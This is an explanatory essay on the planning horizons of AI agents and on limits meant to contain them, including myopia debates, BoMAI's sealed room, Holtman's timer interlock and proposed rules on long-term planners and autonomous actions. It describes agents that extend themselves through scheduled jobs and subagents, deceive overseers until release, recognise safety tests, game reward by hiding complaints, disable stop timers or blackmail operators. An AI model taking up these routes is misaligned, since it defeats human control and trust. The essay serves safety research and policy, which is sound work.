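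On other platforms, the agent sleeps between events. According to Cloudflare's developer guide *long running agents*, the system stores scheduled tasks in a database, and an alarm wakes the agent when one is due. Ordinary timers and unfinished requests are lost when the agent sleeps, but the stored tasks and saved data survive. An agent with permission to add tasks to such a schedule can arrange its own later runs without keeping any process active, and the wait would not count toward a limit on running time.

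Developers can also make processes end when the agent that started them closes. Nous Research documents this rule for subagents of its Hermes agent. When a subagent closes, the software stops every background process it started, including those from earlier turns, and leaves those of its parent and siblings running. A server that has to outlast the subagent should therefore start in the parent's session. Because stopping is the default, the subagent needs no motive to clean up. But the rule covers only processes that the software can track, so a job the subagent has placed with an outside service might continue.

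An overseer with access can read and cancel stored schedules. An agent whose objective ends with its current run has no reason of its own to add or delete an entry. But if a person asks it to check a price every morning, it will set up the job because that completes the request. The job will then keep starting new runs until someone removes it, even after the person no longer needs the price.

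## Whether short-horizon parts make a long-horizon agent

Scheduled jobs, shared notes and teams of subagents can keep a project going for months even if no single run plans more than an hour ahead. If the system as a whole steers towards a distant result, an overseer who checks only the horizon of each part will miss this. The overseer therefore also needs a way to tell whether the whole system has a long horizon.

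### Three tests for a distant aim

"Aiming at a distant outcome" can mean three things, each with its own test.

- Representation: some part of the system holds information about the outcome, such as a map, a forecast or a written goal.
- Value: some part has the outcome among its reasons for acting. By Ward and colleagues' test, that part would lose some of its reason to act if the outcome were certain to happen anyway.
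- Payoff: the whole system behaves differently when someone changes what the outcome is worth and the news reaches the system through its usual channels.

The courier robot that looks fifty steps ahead passes all three tests. Its map shows the far desk, the reward there is its reason for turning right, and it would turn left if that reward fell to zero. The robot that looks only five steps ahead and follows a dispatcher's tokens passes none of the tests until the desk comes into view, because it would collect the tokens whatever the desk was worth. But the dispatcher would stop laying tokens if the desk closed, so the robot and the dispatcher together pass all three. Whether the system counts as a long-horizon agent therefore depends on whether it includes the dispatcher.

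### A causeway, a forest and a company

Suppose a relay of workers spends three years building a stone causeway to an island. They forget everything each night, read a shared notebook each morning, and earn a day's pay each evening for following it. If the notebook's only instruction is "lay forty stones, heading east", nothing in the relay represents the island. If the instruction is "build to the island", the notebook represents it. No worker values the finished causeway in either case, since the pay arrives the same evening.

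If everyone then leaves the island, the workers keep building, so the relay fails the payoff test. Adding the entry "Every Monday, ask whether anyone still lives there, and stop if not" makes it pass. The relay now responds to what the causeway is worth, even though its workers are as forgetful and as indifferent to the island as before.

An imitator can pass the payoff test without such a rule. Suppose a forester plants trees to be felled in sixty years, and a program is scored each day on how well it matches the choices the forester would make. If a new forecast predicts that oak will be worthless by then, the forester would switch to pine, and an accurate program would too. The old records don't cover this situation, so the program probably has to infer what the forecast means for the harvest, but it still picks pine only to raise that day's score. A program that could only repeat old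 choices would fail the payoff test and also imitate the forester badly that day.

In the third case, a company's employees each plan one day ahead and earn a bonus for meeting that day's target. A spreadsheet calculates the targets from a forecast of profit in five years. When parliament passes a law that takes effect in four years, the forecast changes, which changes the next morning's targets and what the staff do. Without the spreadsheet, the company might still adapt to long-run results if an automatic rule closed the least profitable branches every year. But it would adapt only after the results came in, much like the firm that copied its highest-earning robots.

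| System | Does a part represent the distant outcome? | Does a part value it? | Does behaviour change with the payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with a list of daily steps | No | No | No |
| Workers with a goal and a weekly check | Yes, the notebook | No | Yes |
| Accurate imitator of the forester | Probably | No, though the forester does | Yes |
| Company with targets from a forecast | Yes, the spreadsheet | No employee does | Yes |
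| Company that closes its worst branches | No | No | Yes, after a delay |

The payoff test is the best guide to whether the whole system steers toward the distant outcome, because a system that passes it keeps adjusting as circumstances change. The representation test helps an overseer find what to alter, such as the notebook or the spreadsheet. But neither test shows whether any part would lie to people or resist them to protect that outcome. Much of the debate about short-sighted AI is about whether a system can pass both tests without containing such a part.

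### An optimiser that cares only about its next action

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in a 2021 forum post, *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, that a short-horizon planner can reach long-range outcomes. He proposed an optimiser whose goal concerns only its own next action, not that action's effects on the world. His example is a model that tries to produce the action closest to what HCH would do. HCH is a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with the help of many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

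Such a model may reason at length about consequences decades away, because HCH would, but it uses that reasoning to find the action that matches HCH's, not to bring the consequences about. Hubinger concludes that it could do powerful long-term work without ever having an incentive to deceive anyone. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a short-sighted imitator, which would never give a person an unusually simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate later, because the simple plan would be a worse match today.

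A model might still seek more computers to imitate better. Hubinger answers that the goal covers only the action itself, so buying computers is a mismatch unless HCH would have bought them, and better imitation later doesn't count toward the goal. To stop the model from creating far-sighted helpers, Hubinger points to LCDT, a decision rule under which an agent assumes that its actions can't influence any other agent. He treats LCDT as proof that such designs are possible but expects a more natural one to replace it, because a developer using LCDT has to specify what counts as an agent.

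### Where the far-sightedness goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that the horizon of the parts is irrelevant. Suppose people ask an AI to design a tiny machine that has coordinated effects on the world over hours and days. The transistors in the AI's computer contain no models of the future, but nobody concludes that the design is short-sighted. Yudkowsky argued that the work of producing a design with those effects is far-sighted, whatever the components look like.

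The commenter TekhneMakre described this as a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed that description. If a plan succeeds in producing chosen distant consequences, something must have reasoned about those consequences. When people build such a plan out of short-sighted steps, the far-sighted reasoning happens either within some of the steps or in their assembly. It is in the model of the forester in the imitator's case and in the forecast in the company's.

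Hubinger accepts the law but denies that it refutes the proposal, which did not include a claim that the model would avoid thinking about the future. John Wentworth, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that the two sides were using "myopia" differently. On his reading, Yudkowsky uses it to describe a problem, and a long-range problem needs a long-range solver, while Hubinger uses it to describe what the solver is trying to achieve.

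Another commenter, dxu, extended the objection by arguing that an imitator that copies a far-sighted process in full also copies any tendency to deceive, while one that copies too little to pick up deception has probably lost the planning ability that made the process worth copying. Hubinger agrees that imitating a deceiver produces deception, but replies that developers should choose a process that wouldn't deceive. They can't run HCH itself because it would need far too much computation. He also concedes that HCH is probably too weak for the most demanding tasks, and suggests stronger goals, such as outputting the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgement with the evidence.

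Yudkowsky also expects that, even if a trusted person exists, imitations of that person will be imperfect, and that the errors will become deadly once the imitations do vast amounts of work. Hubinger agrees that it would be unsafe to scale up a model merely because it behaves like someone trustworthy, because training could have produced a model with some other goal that happens to lead to similar behaviour. He therefore considers describing a safe short-sighted optimiser one of the easier steps in his plan, and expects training a model that fits the description to be harder.

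Both sides accept that the system would represent distant outcomes and respond to changes in their value. They disagree about whether such reasoning can keep serving a goal that ends with the next action. Nobody in the exchange offered an experiment, and Hubinger's argument shows at most that such an optimiser could exist.

On Hubinger's view, an overseer should limit the optimiser's goal, not how far it looks ahead, because a tight time limit would make it a worse imitator without making it more honest. On Yudkowsky's view, the overseer has to measure the horizon of the finished work, so an AI that produces a thirty-year plan counts as far-sighted even if none of its components looks far ahead.

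### A subagent inside an imitator

A model trained only to predict might still contain a subagent, a component with its own goals. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a short-term predictive goal gives a subagent little reason to seek power. Michael Cohen also co-wrote the proposal to forbid sufficiently capable long-term planners, so the argument is part of an attempt to work out which kinds of AI need such rules.

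Cohen and Hutter address a worry about a component that decides what the predictor should think about next. Its goal is an accurate prediction, so it might calculate that controlling all the world's computers would improve accuracy. They answer that seizing resources makes most sense for long-term goals, whereas the prediction is due almost at once.

Their main reply is that the component should favour a simple model of what its choices affect. In this model, they affect only a computation that ends when the prediction comes out. In a more complex model, they affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. The component's past experience fits both models equally well, because engineers build computers so that a running computation doesn't disturb its surroundings. By Occam's razor, the component should therefore favour the simple one. It may know a great deal about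 the Earth, since it has to predict people who live there, but it has no evidence that its own choices reach them before the computation ends.

They make a similar argument about a subagent that imitates people well during training so that it can pursue another goal after release. Training adjusts the network after each prediction, and the subagent doesn't need to believe that its world continues past the next adjustment. It would also contribute nothing useful, because another component has to work out what a person would do and the subagent only passes the answer on. A fixed rule could do that just as well, so training should tend to replace the subagent or use its part of the network for something more useful.

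These arguments are about which beliefs and components are likely, and Cohen and Hutter say that the one about replacement isn't conclusive. The argument about beliefs is weaker once a model uses tools or reads notes from its earlier runs. Its experience then includes effects that its actions had on the world after a single computation ended, so a component of the model has a reason to take the complex picture seriously.

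The argument starts from the fact that no human has ever taken total control of humanity, so an AI that did so would be a poor imitation of one. That is good evidence about ordinary situations, but weaker evidence about situations where an AI could take control, because no human has ever had that opportunity. The argument also has little bearing on distant outcomes in general. An AI imitating a forester would plant trees for a harvest in sixty years, even with no hidden subagent.

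The argument for pure imitators doesn't cover most leading models now. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that developers take a purely predictive model, train it further by reinforcement learning, and penalise it for straying too far from the original. They found that this penalty doesn't reliably control the agent. An overseer who accepts the argument would therefore check the horizon of all training after the predictive stage, and also check any channel through which the model observes the later effects of its own actions.

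### Short-sighted agents that act for later

*Open Problems with Myopia* gives cases in which an agent values only its immediate reward but still acts as if it valued the future. In one setup, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode but lowers its reward in the next by 10. A short-sighted agent should press the button every time. An agent that doesn't press it gives up immediate reward for later reward, which the post compares to deceiving overseers during training in order to gain after release.

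An agent may choose not to press because it expects its predecessors to reason as it does. Each agent gets −9 if they all press (1 from its own press, minus 10 from its predecessor's) and 0 if none of them do. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did therefore prefers not to press, even though it cares only about its own episode.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that is sure it is at step 5 presses the button, but an agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance it is past step 1,000 does not, because it expects to lose more than 1 by pressing.

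In a stranger case, an agent can press one of two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the current agent a reward of 1. The second takes 1 from the current agent and gives the previous agent 10. The current agent might press the second button because it could be a simulation that the previous agent is running to decide whether to let it exist, and pressing that button would improve its chances of existing. If it already exists, it seems to have no reason to give up the reward. An agent that reasons as if it might be a simulation may defer to the aims of earlier versions of itself.

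Finally, an agent may have the short-sighted goal of not pressing buttons. Every sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

The payoff test helps separate these cases. Suppose the penalty in the next episode falls from 10 to 0.5. If every agent presses, each now ends up with 0.5 instead of 0, so the agent that reasoned about its predecessors starts pressing. The agent that dislikes pressing buttons still doesn't press. The two behaved identically before the change, but only the first was responding to future consequences.

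The post considers giving agents a deliberately limited decision theory. Such an agent would always defect against copies of itself, never doubt which step it is at, and never build or become an agent that reasons differently. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, meets several of the others, but an agent that follows it can often do better by rewriting itself to follow a different theory.

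If these cases are realistic, inspecting one episode isn't enough to show that an agent has a short horizon. An overseer has to change the reward in a later episode and check whether the agent's behaviour in the earlier one also changes.

Short-horizon parts may also develop longer horizons. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers AIs that want only to score well on the current task. They are safer than AIs with a shared long-term goal, partly because one copy has little reason to protect another. But if a single copy develops an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, it might spread that goal to other copies through shared context or persistent memory, so the goal may need to arise only once. The piece describes this as speculation, but it implies that an AI's planning horizon could lengthen after it is measured at release.

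### Leaving the strategy to people

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people can get most of the benefit of AI without building far-sighted systems. They call a goal short-term if people can judge its result, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as a company's strategy for the next decade, has results that nobody can assess with confidence until much later.

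They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They accept that an AI capable of long-term strategy may one day exist, but doubt that it would have a decisive advantage over people assisted by short-term AI.

Extra skill at processing information helps less as the horizon grows. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones a few days ahead, but a few months ahead both do little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to be similarly unpredictable. They also cite Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. The scores are weak evidence because they reflect who gets the job, not how much better a more able person would do it.

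The other reason is that training gets little signal from distant rewards. A small risk of a dead end at each step compounds over a long task, as small errors do, and makes the reward very hard to reach. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and thought these systems were unlikely to develop long-term goals unless such goals helped them meet those objectives.

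They illustrate this with GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict one word at a time. Writing "blah" again and again could have raised its accuracy over a whole page, since a few bad predictions would have made all the later ones easy. GPT-3 didn't learn to do this because its training scored each prediction separately. Their second example is a programming AI that writes the tests for its own future code. They argue that if training rewards each task separately, the AI would have no incentive to write a faulty test now to make later rewards easier to get. In the MONA experiments, by contrast, the model trained on both rewards together learned to write trivial tests.

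Training practice has since moved away from their premise. In 2022 they could say that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and simple settings, but it is now a standard part of training leading models. Moonshot used it to train an orchestrator, which shows that it can cover long stretches of delegated work.

Training an AI on mistakes discovered later can also lengthen its horizon. Suppose an AI writes software and earns reward according to what users report in the first hour. It learns to hide complaints. Months later the developers find out, label those cases as failures and train on them. Each task still takes an hour, but the penalty now arrives after months. If 95 per cent of candidate models optimise only for the first hour's reports and 5 per cent optimise for never being found out, this correction favours the 5 per cent.

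The essay's definition of a goal also has the awkward consequence that a group of short-term systems can have a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman say an agent has a goal if pursuing it is the simplest explanation of the agent's past actions. The simplest explanation of three years of stone-laying is that the relay was building a causeway to the island, although this doesn't explain any individual worker's choices. They would presumably answer that people supply the goal, as the chief executive does in their first firm. An overseer who follows them would limit each AI to work that someone can evaluate soon after it is finished, and would check that a person still sets the strategy that connects the pieces.

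### Plans that people can judge but not write

Carlsmith applies a similar idea to AI safety research. Much of that research consists of tasks such as finding bugs, running short experiments, testing security and drafting papers for people to review. He thinks models with short-term goals could do many of these tasks, because people can reward each result soon after it arrives.

Short-horizon planners may not be enough for some tasks. One objection is that preventing disaster will require a "pivotal act", something large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and that only a powerful optimiser with long-term goals could carry it out. Carlsmith gives this some weight but thinks its proponents confuse long-range work with a long-range goal.

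His example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan, then proposes each next step as events unfold. It optimises only for the reward the person gives for its latest proposal, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that lead to the money, so together they reach a distant goal that the person couldn't have reached alone.

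Together, the person and the AI pass all three tests. The AI represents the billion dollars, the person values it, and the AI's proposals would change if the person's goal changed. The AI itself aims only for approval of its next step, so it lacks the usual reason to gather power for later use. If the person judges badly, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is a milder failure than plans for a takeover.

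He lists several reasons to remain pessimistic. People may be unable to perform the hardest tasks or to check the results. Developers may not have enough control over the goals their models end up with. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term one, and competitors who train long-term agents directly may get better results.

Redwood Research considers the difficulty of checking work especially serious for safety research. An AI that optimizes for high scores puts its effort into whatever its reviewers can measure. Benchmarks reveal much of the poor work in capabilities research, but a flawed safety argument may look convincing for a long time. Short-sighted AIs could therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

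People also want AI to care about some distant outcomes, which is a reason to give it a longer horizon. If someone asks a model for help with a bomb, its developer wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. An agent whose objective ended with the conversation would have no reason of its own to refuse because of that later harm. Carlsmith suggests that people could prevent some long-term harms by thinking through the consequences of a model's proposals themselves. On this view, we need to measure how far ahead the reviewers can reliably judge as well as how far the AI's objective extends, since any harm beyond the reviewers' limit is outside both horizons.

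## Limits drawn around the whole system

Capping how far a planner looks ahead doesn't restrict the notes it leaves, the helpers it starts or the people who act on its advice. Some proposals therefore limit the whole system by restricting what the agent can affect, how long it may run, whether anyone may build it, or how much it may do before a person steps in.

### A sealed room

If it is capable enough, an agent that maximises reward could get the most by taking control of whatever supplies the reward, then stopping anyone from taking it back. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that would have no use for such control even if it knew exactly how to get it.

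BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave through the room's only door, every remaining step earns 0, and the episode ends before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode. Each episode also has a time limit.

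A longer version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), includes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes and enters replies by blocking laser beams. There is a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the boxes. If the pressure rises in either one, the setup erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. The designers consider this arrangement much less dangerous for the operator than coal mining, and think a country or a large company could afford it.

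The argument that BoMAI has no reason to influence the outside world has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all of the episode's rewards.
4. Changing the outside world therefore can't help it earn the rewards it is pursuing.

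The argument needs both an objective limited to the current episode and a physical barrier, here the sealed room. Without the room, an agent with an internet connection could pay someone to tamper with its reward before the episode ended. An agent inside the room that cared about later episodes could still use the operator as a messenger. In Carlsmith's example of an episode-limited model, safety depended on a takeover taking longer than the episode. Speed doesn't matter in the sealed room, because any plan that relies on the outside world can only start after the episode ends.

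BoMAI can still gain by influencing the operator. It loses the remaining rewards if the door is opened early, so it has an incentive to persuade the operator to stay until the time limit.

### What the agent has to believe

The four steps describe what would actually earn BoMAI reward, but BoMAI chooses actions based on what it predicts will earn reward. It starts with a long list of possible world models, gives more weight to those that predict its experience well, and plans each episode with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The mentor is more likely to take over when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it, and does so less and less over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, provided the true world model is on its list and the mentor's actual policy is among the mentor policies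 it considers.

However, a model can predict BoMAI's experience perfectly and still be dangerous. One model might treat the reward as the number the operator enters, and another as the number the computer stores. If nobody has tampered with the computer's memory, both fit the evidence equally well. Under the second model, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that alters the stored number.

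To make BoMAI favour the harmless model, its designers penalise models for the memory they use during an episode. In that time, a model has to predict observations and rewards with only n cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't produce any rewards. If a model's rewards depend only on the room, it can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world. A model in which rewards depend on how BoMAI's actions change the outside world has to simulate it before the episode ends, which should take extra cells.

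Each model's starting weight is proportional to βⁿ, where β is between 0 and 1 and n is the number of cells the model needs. With β at 0.5, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise similar one. If the two always make the same predictions, experience never changes that ratio.

### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. An agent that plans with a benign model sees nothing to gain outside the room. Their theorem on eventual benignity states that

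Pr(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. The proof also uses the facts that BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate about the consequences of BoMAI's actual behaviour and that, with a harsh enough penalty, it very probably ends up using no more memory than the perfectly accurate model. A sufficiently accurate model that wasn't benign would use more, so BoMAI wouldn't be planning with it.

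The theorem doesn't specify the episode at which this starts, and for any fixed penalty some chance of failure remains. For the period before that, the designers offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. It could learn this from the mentor's episodes.

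The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard to see whether larger tasks needed larger neural networks. The networks' widest layers had 20 units or fewer for the two smallest tasks, and 400 and 1,600 for the two largest. But the two largest tasks were the same size by their measure, so task size can't explain the fourfold difference between them. They also compared unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption concerns a room and a larger world that contains it. They present the data only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

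A harsh penalty also slows learning, because the true model needs memory too and so starts with less weight. As that weight falls, the guaranteed upper limit on how much help BoMAI needs from its mentor rises.

### Memory, helpers and successors in the box

BoMAI keeps a complete record of every earlier episode, so something it learned in January can improve its advice in June. But its objective counts only reward from the current episode, so it has no reason to prepare anything for a later one. Because BoMAI already knows from the record what its predecessors did, it also avoids a problem from *Open Problems with Myopia*, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessors did.

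During an episode, BoMAI can delegate only to the operator. Its only output is text on a screen, and the operator has no other machine and can't reach the inside of the computer.

Once the door opens, the design no longer limits what happens. Suppose the operator asks for a program to manage a warehouse, rewards a convincing answer, then leaves and installs the program, which runs for years. Like the courier robot with its sorting machine, BoMAI had no reason to make the program last or to make it safe to leave running. The people who install the program supply its long-range purpose and are responsible for checking it.

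Checking BoMAI's answers may be difficult, because it earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not the answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that if an answer proves wrong, a better-informed team could return and ask BoMAI for the best argument that its next proposal will fail. They regard this kind of deception as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, since BoMAI has no goals outside the room. That is reasonable as long as people can recover from the damage done by the first wrong answer. The 2021 version adds a variant in which two agents debate in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

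BoMAI's designers take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward. But it can affect that world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by not using anything BoMAI wrote. This defense is fairly strong, because a threat works only if the operator understands it, and an operator who understands it knows to discard the episode's work.

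### What the room costs

No one could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Its designers hope that developers of practical systems will use the room and the episode rule, but the theorem wouldn't automatically apply to those systems.

A boxed agent would also be slow to use. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen said that people could build one but that it couldn't deal with the economy at high frequency, because everything it learned would have to wait until the door opened. How much this matters depends on the job. Carlini's compiler agents worked without internet access, so a similar project might fit inside a sealed room with its own test machines. An agent that answers email or watches prices couldn't do its job there. Cohen's interviewer expected businesses to build agents without this constraint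 unless someone made them accept it.

### A stop that the planner leaves out

A timer is a much simpler limit. One of Holtman's safety interlocks stops the agent after a set number of steps, T_max. The agent then does nothing or follows a shutdown routine that its designers prepared. Holtman includes the timer in case the people responsible for the stop button can no longer press it.

The agent chooses its actions using a model called the planning world. This model leaves out the timer that exists in the learning world, so the agent plans as if nothing could stop it.

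Suppose the courier robot looks fifty steps ahead and a timer stops it after five moves. If its planning model includes the timer, the robot can gain by disabling the timer or by starting a second robot to finish the delivery. If the model omits the timer, it predicts that the robot will finish the journey itself. Under that model, disabling the timer or starting a second robot would only delay the parcel, so the robot drives right until the timer stops it at the fifth cell.

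The parcel is then stuck in the corridor, because a robot doesn't prepare for a stop that isn't in its plan. Like any run cap, the timer limits the whole journey only if it keeps counting across restarts.

Designers could instead include the stop in the planning model and reward the agent for accepting it, but the reward would have to make stopping worth exactly as much as carrying on. If carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, it has a reason to resist a stop worth 9 and a reason to bring about a stop worth 11. Leaving the stop out of the model avoids the need to match the two values.

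BoMAI is therefore safe only if it correctly predicts when its rewards end, whereas Holtman's agent is safer because its planning model is wrong in one respect.

The false model removes only the direct reason to interfere with a stop. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent that considers threatening people until they help. In its planning world, as in the real one, people resist threats more readily when they can reach a stop button, so the agent has a reason to block the button first. It should have less reason to block a timer, because the people it threatens can't use one. The agent might still damage the timer by accident, through a random exploratory action or a mistake in its world model. Holtman concludes that no single mechanism can reduce the risk to zero and recommends several overlapping ones.

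### Banning long-term planners

A rule for developers can apply before anyone builds the agent. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen and colleagues want a ban on building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and mandatory reporting to help prevent unlawful development.

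They argue for a ban instead of a safety test because a test could be either dangerous or misleading. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it what looks like an opportunity to escape. The agent may take the opportunity if it is real, while a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well until its release. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen added that such tests could work for years on weaker agents, with hundreds of papers to support them, and then fail on the first agent that recognised the test.

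Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even excellent, and that a ban would prohibit some of these. The ban would apply only above a certain level of capability, and Cohen would relax it once researchers could verify that such an agent was safe. Lawmakers would need a measurable stand-in for capability, and the proposal's only specific suggestion is the resources used in training, such as computing power.

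The word "designed" in the definition is open to interpretation. A developer might train a model on short tasks and sell it to a customer who runs it in a loop with a notepad and a goal for next year. The customer's system could then meet the definition even if the model alone does not.

### Counting autonomous actions

An alternative is to regulate what agents do instead of how people build them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that computing power is a poor measure of the risk from agents that plan. Training compute does not include the reasoning an agent does after training. The compute used for that reasoning is hard to attribute to one run, because a later run or another agent can reuse stored results, and many copies can work on the same problem at once. Memory and delegation therefore defeat a limit on compute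 for the same reasons that they defeat a cap on each run.

Osogami proposes limiting the number of actions an agent takes before a person intervenes. Developers would first remove actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a weapon. The remaining risk would come from long sequences of individually harmless actions. The simplest version of the rule lets agents take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. An agent that can't finish within T actions has to consult a person and continue under close supervision.

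The rule depends only on the agent's actions, not on the state of the world, because nobody can observe the whole world or list every condition that might precede a catastrophe. The count could also include only actions that affect people, machines or other software, which would exclude steps such as generating a word during reasoning.

For a group of agents, Osogami replaces the sequence with a graph that shows how each agent's actions feed into the others', and applies the same limit to the size of the whole graph. A central controller could track the graph's size, but without one the agents would have to tell one another what they had done. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

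In one possible version of the scheme, a developer would submit three things to a regulator: a list of the actions the agent may take alone, the longest sequence it may take and how the developer counts it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent could keep its own count and shut down at the limit, perhaps because its objective includes the limit. Putting the limit in the objective is the reverse of Holtman's design, which keeps the stop out of the agent's planning. It could also give the agent a reason to leave a guard process running if the agent is unsure whether its shutdown will work.

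The evidence would be hard to gather. An agent with only ten possible actions can produce ten billion sequences of ten actions, so any test would cover only a small sample. Osogami also notes that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen in advance. Its record on short sequences would be perfect until then, so the regulator would keep raising its limit. Osogami presents the scheme as a baseline for further research and accepts that it would slow the growth of agents' autonomy, which is part of the scheme's purpose.

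### What each rule would count

The two proposals treat the routes around a horizon cap differently.

| Route | Ban on long-term planning agents | Limit on autonomous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Covers a planner with a distant goal, however few choices it makes | Counts one action or many, depending on how the developer defines an action |
| Restarted runs | Covers a run that pursues the distant goal, but perhaps not one that only follows notes | Covers the whole project only if an automatic restart doesn't reset the count |
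| Subagents | Covers the orchestrator, but not a courier with a five-cell leg | Counts every agent's actions together |
| Successors | Covers a capable, far-sighted agent, but not a nightly copying job | Covers agents that report to the shared count, but may count a scheduled job only once |

The ban's definition measures the horizon in time, so taking longer steps doesn't exempt a planner. It also seems to cover a planner that looks only one step ahead but uses a long-range value estimate, since that planner still prefers whatever best serves the distant goal. The definition is harder to apply to a system in which no single part has such a preference. In the million-move puzzle, for example, a regulator could apply it only by treating the controlling program and all its agents as one algorithm.

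The ban would not cover BoMAI if its episodes were short, because BoMAI compares plans by the reward they earn before the door opens. This fits the ban's purpose, which is to keep out agents with a reason to resist control over the long term.

The action limit handles delegation better. A tree of 111 subagents that takes 5,550 steps counts as 5,550 actions if every step affects the outside world. This works like a shared delegation budget, except that an agent can get more actions by asking a person. But the limit doesn't restrict planning. An agent could spend a month on a fifty-year plan, and the count would stay at zero if its reasoning had no outside effect. Carrying out the plan would use up the allowance, unless the agent could hand the plan to a person or start it with a few large actions.

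Developers have a reason to define large actions, because each counts as only one action toward the limit. If the approved list includes "drive to the far desk" as one action, a courier limited to five actions can cover two hundred cells. Osogami expects the list to improve safety because developers would have to state everything their agents may do. A regulator would also have to check how much an agent can do within each listed action.

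In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring and controlling the agency of language model agents directly. They treat agency as a system property separate from intelligence, so a regulator could in principle cap agency at a lower level without requiring a less intelligent model.

### Current law and agents that keep running

The European Union's AI Act still uses training compute for one of its main thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider then has extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation. An American executive order of October 2023 also centred on training compute, but President Trump later repealed it. Training compute is the same whether the model answers one question or works for a year with a thousand subagents, so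 this kind of threshold can't limit run length, persistence or delegation.

Policy groups disagree about whether to write stricter rules for agents yet. Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* advises policymakers to gather evidence first, for example in sandboxes and testbeds, because too little is known about how people will use agents. Cohen's dilemma is an objection to relying on such tests for the most capable agents. It has less force for the quantities that matter here, because a testbed can record how often an agent restarted, how many subagents it started and what it left running without relying on the agent to reveal its intentions.

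Some vendors already limit these things for practical reasons. ChatBotKit does so with its fifteen-minute runs, and Nous Research with its rule for background processes. Neither limit prevents a customer from keeping an agent running. Suppose a ChatBotKit agent starts a new run every fifteen minutes and takes ten outside actions in each. Under a limit of 1,000 autonomous actions across all runs, a person would have to step in after about 25 hours. If the count reset with each run, the agent could continue for years without anyone stepping in.
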